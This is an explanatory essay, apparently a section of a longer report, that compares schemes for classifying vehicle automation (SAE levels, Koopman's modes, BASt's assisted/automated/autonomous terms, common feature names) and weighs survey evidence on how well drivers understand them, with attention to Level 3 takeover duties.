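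Mobileye has a commercial interest in these categories. It coined the term "Level 2+", which SAE rejects, and it sells the technology for such systems. Its usage has also changed. Mobileye's *Level 3 Autonomy Explained* treats "hands-off/eyes-off" as another name for Level 3 and says the driver must be ready to take back control, whereas the car's safety didn't depend on this under the 2023 definition.

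*What Are the SAE Levels of Automated Driving* (Wheel Bearings, 2023) describes a finer scale that records whether the person's feet, hands, eyes and brain are "on" or "off". Including the brain makes it possible to describe a Level 3 user, who may look away from the road but has to stay alert enough to respond. But the brain is the hardest of the four to check, since a camera can show where a driver is looking but not what she is thinking about.

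### Koopman's modes

Philip Koopman, the engineer who argued that a Waymo requesting remote help drops to Level 2, has revised his alternative to the SAE levels several times. Koopman (2021), in *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes*, proposed five modes for public discussion and kept the SAE levels for engineers. He asked who drives, who is responsible for driving safely, and who does the other jobs that safety requires, such as buckling up children, securing cargo and helping after a crash. The SAE levels ignore these other jobs. He calls a slow shuttle with a conductor "automated" because someone on board still has those jobs, and a robotaxi "autonomous" because nobody on board has them.

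Koopman (2022), in *Simplified Proposal for Vehicle Automation Modes*, dropped the "automated" mode and kept four:

| Mode | What the person does | Who is responsible for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance | Drives, and always does some of the steering | The driver, as in any car |
| Supervised automation | Watches the road while the car keeps its lane and speed, and makes the turns herself | The driver, unless the system is defective |
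| Autonomous operation | Nothing | The vehicle's automation |
| Vehicle testing | Supervises as a trained safety driver | The organisation running the test |

Koopman thinks that ordinary drivers can't safely supervise a car that makes its own turns at intersections, so he classes such a car as a test vehicle even if its maker sells it to the public. He wants to close what he calls the "Level 2 loophole", which lets companies test immature automation without oversight by claiming that a human supervisor makes it Level 2.

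He admits that this boundary is controversial and calls it his best estimate. His reasoning is plausible. A driver supervising a left turn may not know the car is about to pull out in front of oncoming traffic until it moves, and braking then is much harder than waiting for a gap.

The boundary might work in a regulation, but it would make a poor label for drivers. Under the 2022 modes, anyone using FSD in a city would be an untrained test driver, and Tesla would be responsible for safety. The law, however, holds the driver responsible. Koopman describes how responsibility ought to be divided, so an owner who learned her duties from this scheme would misunderstand her legal position.

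Koopman's *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024) returned to SAE's numbers. It would class a Level 2 feature as Level 2+ if the feature could change roads at an intersection or interchange. Koopman asked lawmakers to put this definition into the bills then before Congress and state legislatures, and to regulate Level 2+ together with Level 3. He argued that drivers using either level lose track of the traffic and may need 10 or 30 seconds to re-engage. This proposal is more practical than calling the cars test vehicles, because the public already drives them. However, it puts a highway system that takes exits in the same class as one that handles city traffic lights.

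Koopman's modes have had some influence. PAVE, a coalition that educates the public about automated vehicles, shared the 2022 version in *Simplified Proposal for Vehicle Automation Modes*. In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, Widen and Koopman proposed a liability law based on four similar modes, with rules for when responsibility passes from the computer to the human. They also wanted to stop companies from escaping liability too easily by blaming the driver. Koopman still uses the SAE numbers himself, as in the title of his *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*.

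### Germany's three modes

BASt, the German highway research institute, sorts the SAE levels by the role of the person in the driver's seat. Shi, in *User-Centered Communication of Automated Driving to Promote Road Safety*, explains the three modes:

- Assisted (Levels 1 and 2): she is the driver, and must watch the road and correct the system.
- Automated (Level 3): she is a user, who may do other things but must respond when the car asks.
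- Autonomous (Levels 4 and 5): she is a passenger.

BASt's *User communication* gives Tesla Autopilot as an example of the assisted mode, so readers don't have to work out from the name whether they must watch the road.

Shi wants campaigns to teach people what to do rather than publicise misuse. People tend to copy what they think others do, so she worries that a headline like IIHS's about "many people" treating their cars as self-driving could encourage the habit. That is possible, but her evidence comes from research on other behaviour, such as texting at the wheel, not on drivers using automation. Her advice for Level 3 is more clearly useful. International rules give the user at least 10 seconds after an alert, and Shi recommends that users check the traffic in that time before switching the system off.

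Of the new ways to classify automation, BASt's has the best record of official use. Shi reports that the transport ministry's Round Table on Automated Driving adopted it and that Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, and ADAC, Germany's largest motoring club, apply it. *Politische Perspektiven*, a presentation by the ministry official Krüger (2021), uses the same three terms, preceded by a fourth, "manual". The KBA's explanation, *Levels of Automation*, shows the modes alongside the SAE levels. The name "Tesla Assisted Driving" also contains BASt's word for that kind of system, "assisted", though Tesla may or may not have chosen it for that reason.

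### Common names for features

Carmakers also sell the same function under different names. An initiative to agree on common names began publicly in 2018, according to Consumer Reports' *Clearing the Confusion* (2020). The July 2022 version of *Clearing the Confusion*, by AAA, Consumer Reports, J.D. Power, the National Safety Council, PAVE and SAE, defines 23 features.

"Lane keeping assistance", for example, steers only when the car nears a line, whereas "lane centering assistance" steers continuously. A car that combines lane centering with adaptive cruise control has "active driving assistance", which by definition the driver must constantly supervise. "Remote parking assistance" moves a car in or out of a parking space while the driver stands outside. The list places it at Level 2 because the driver must still supervise, whereas the Munich judges put Tesla's summoning feature at Level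 5.

The list has no names for Level 3 systems or robotaxis, and its backers don't ask carmakers to give up their brand names. The same Tesla system could therefore appear as "active driving assistance" in a buying guide and as "Self-Driving" on the car's screen.

Use of the list is voluntary. Consumer Reports sees widespread industry support for consumer-friendly terms but has also complained of a "dizzying array of names and symbols" that can differ between one car's advertisements, menus, buttons and manual. The National Academies' *Evaluating and Delivering Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Education* (2025) took its features from the list, then added tables of the names people would need to search for. The list seems more useful to educators as a reference for terms than to carmakers as a naming standard.

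### Three systems under each scheme

A highway assistance system might keep the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver's hands stay on the wheel. A city-street system might make turns and stop at lights while the driver, who may let go of the wheel, must still watch the road. A robotaxi might have nobody in the front seats and use software that can request advice from remote staff.

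| Scheme | Highway assistant | City-street system | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Level 2 | Level 2 | Level 4 |
| *Driving Automation Definitions* | You're driving | You're driving | You're not driving |
| Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz | Eyes-on/hands-on | Eyes-on/hands-off | No driver |
| Wheel Bearings | Only feet off | Feet and hands off | All four off |
| Koopman, 2021 | Supervised | Road testing | Autonomous |
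| Koopman, 2022 | Supervised automation | Vehicle testing | Autonomous operation |
| Koopman, 2024 | Level 2 | Level 2+ | Level 4 |
| BASt | Assisted | Assisted | Autonomous |
| Common feature names | Active driving assistance | Active driving assistance (nearest name) | No name |

The schemes disagree most about the city-street system. SAE and BASt group it with the highway assistant because the driver has the same duty in both, but this grouping doesn't show how much harder that duty may be in a city. Mobileye's scheme separates the two only because the city-street system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. If its maker required hands on the wheel, both systems would be "eyes-on/hands-on", the same category as a car that only brakes in an emergency. Koopman would still separate them, because his boundary depends on whether the system makes turns.

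Most of the schemes also leave out remote assistance. Koopman counts a robotaxi that receives help as autonomous if the car notices the problem and asks for help itself, and if it remains responsible for safety. Waymo designed its cars to do both, but one illegally passed a school bus after a remote agent gave it incorrect information, so they may not always meet the safety condition. Tesla's remote staff can take over a stopped taxi and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. That would probably count as a different mode under Koopman's scheme, but under Mobileye's the car would still be labeled "No driver" while a person drove it remotely.

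The schemes even use the same words for different levels. An "automated" car is at Level 3 for BASt, but at Level 4 or 5 in Koopman's 2021 guide. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues, 2023) uses the word for Levels 1 to 3. "Highly automated" means Level 3 in the German usage described in heise online's *Driving automation*, but Level 4 in a Swiss chart by the accident-prevention body BFU (2025). A driver who learned one scheme and then read another could wrongly conclude that she was allowed to look away.

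### A test of six names

*Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* (Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, 2018) compared new names and definitions with SAE's. The researchers, from MIT's AgeLab and Consumer Reports, surveyed 292 experienced drivers online in July 2018. Of these, 181 saw one of three new sets, and the other 111 saw SAE's.

For each of six types of automation, people ticked the tasks they would do themselves (braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the environment, or responding in an emergency) or ticked "none of these". They scored one point for each of the five boxes they correctly ticked or left blank. The researchers then compared the best-scoring new name for each type with SAE's name.

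| Best new name | Average score out of 5 | SAE's name | Which scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention Technology | 3.05 | No Driving Automation | SAE's |
| Assisted Driving | 3.52 | Driver Assistance | New |
| Supervised Driving | 2.65 | Partial Driving Automation | No significant difference |
| Self-Driving Test Vehicle | 2.53 | Conditional Driving Automation | New |
| Conditional Self-Driving | 1.62 | High Driving Automation | SAE's |
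| Driverless | 3.06 | Full Driving Automation | No significant difference |

The overall average was 2.77, and someone who tossed a coin for each box would average 2.5, so people learned very little from the definitions under either set of names. The result for "Supervised Driving" is especially discouraging because that name covers the systems that most need a clear one. It also fits the later British finding that adding "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving" did little to improve people's understanding of how attentive the driver must be.

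The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the names, because the definitions changed along with them and picking the best of three new names gave the new set an advantage. A "self-driving test vehicle" and a Level 3 car are also different things, so the correct answers about them differ. The researchers recruited largely through MIT websites, and participants were in their early sixties on average.

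The wording of the question may partly explain the very low score for "Conditional Self-Driving". The definition described a car that drives itself only in some conditions, such as on highways, and the correct answer was "none of these". But the question didn't specify that the system was on. Someone who reasonably ticked all four tasks because she would drive the rest of the way herself scored zero.

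Czupi and Shi's later experiment gives BASt's terms only limited support, because the displays with those names also reminded people of their role.

### Two classes and the Level 3 car

People in the MIT survey best understood the types of system at either end of the scale. Seppelt and colleagues therefore suggested telling consumers only whether they are "driving" or "riding". They didn't test those two words, and people who understand the extremes might still put a system from the middle in the wrong class.

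There is still a good case for two classes. A driver about to pick up her phone needs to know whether she must watch the road, not whether her system is at Level 1 or Level 2. The British authorisation scheme relies on a similar distinction. Koopman is also concerned that an advanced supervised system is harder to watch well than a basic one, and a finer scale may suggest that it needs less watching.

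Proponents of two classes disagree on where to divide them. BFU draws the line between Levels 2 and 3, because from Level 3 up the person isn't driving even if she is in the driver's seat. Dong and colleagues draw it between Levels 3 and 4, as did Koopman (2023) in testimony to Congress, where he distinguished computers that may need a human driver from those that don't. Seppelt and colleagues give two criteria that conflict at Level 3. They call it "driving" if the design expects someone in the driver's seat, but they also say the distinction depends on who is responsible for controlling the car and watching the road, which would make Level 3 "riding".

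A person using a Level 3 car may read, but must stay awake to take over when the car asks. If the car gives her ten seconds' notice at 40 miles per hour, it will travel nearly 600 feet in that time. If she has learned only that she needn't watch the road, she might think she can sleep. Putting the car in the "must watch" class would keep her awake, but the label would be false, and it could teach her to ignore the same label when the car switches to a Level 2 system. In 2021, Koopman put Level 3 under "supervised" on the grounds that SAE makes the person monitor the car. That overstates the person's duty, since SAE expects her to notice obvious failures, not to watch the road.

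*Driving Automation Definitions* handles the case better by distinguishing the reasons the occupant might have to drive. At Level 3 she may have to take over to keep the car safe, whereas at Level 4 she may have to take over only to reach her destination. Sleeping through a Level 4 request might make her late for work, but sleeping through a Level 3 request could kill her. This difference justifies a separate class for Level 3, so BASt's three modes are a better fit than two classes for the cars that SAE's standard now allows.

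The other solution is to change the cars. Koopman's 2022 proposal would forbid a car driving autonomously to depend on a human takeover for safety, and Mobileye's would require an eyes-off car to be able to reach the shoulder. If every car that let drivers look away could stop safely without their help, two classes would tell drivers enough to stay safe. Until then, drivers of Level 3 cars also need to know that they must stay awake and take over when the car alerts them.
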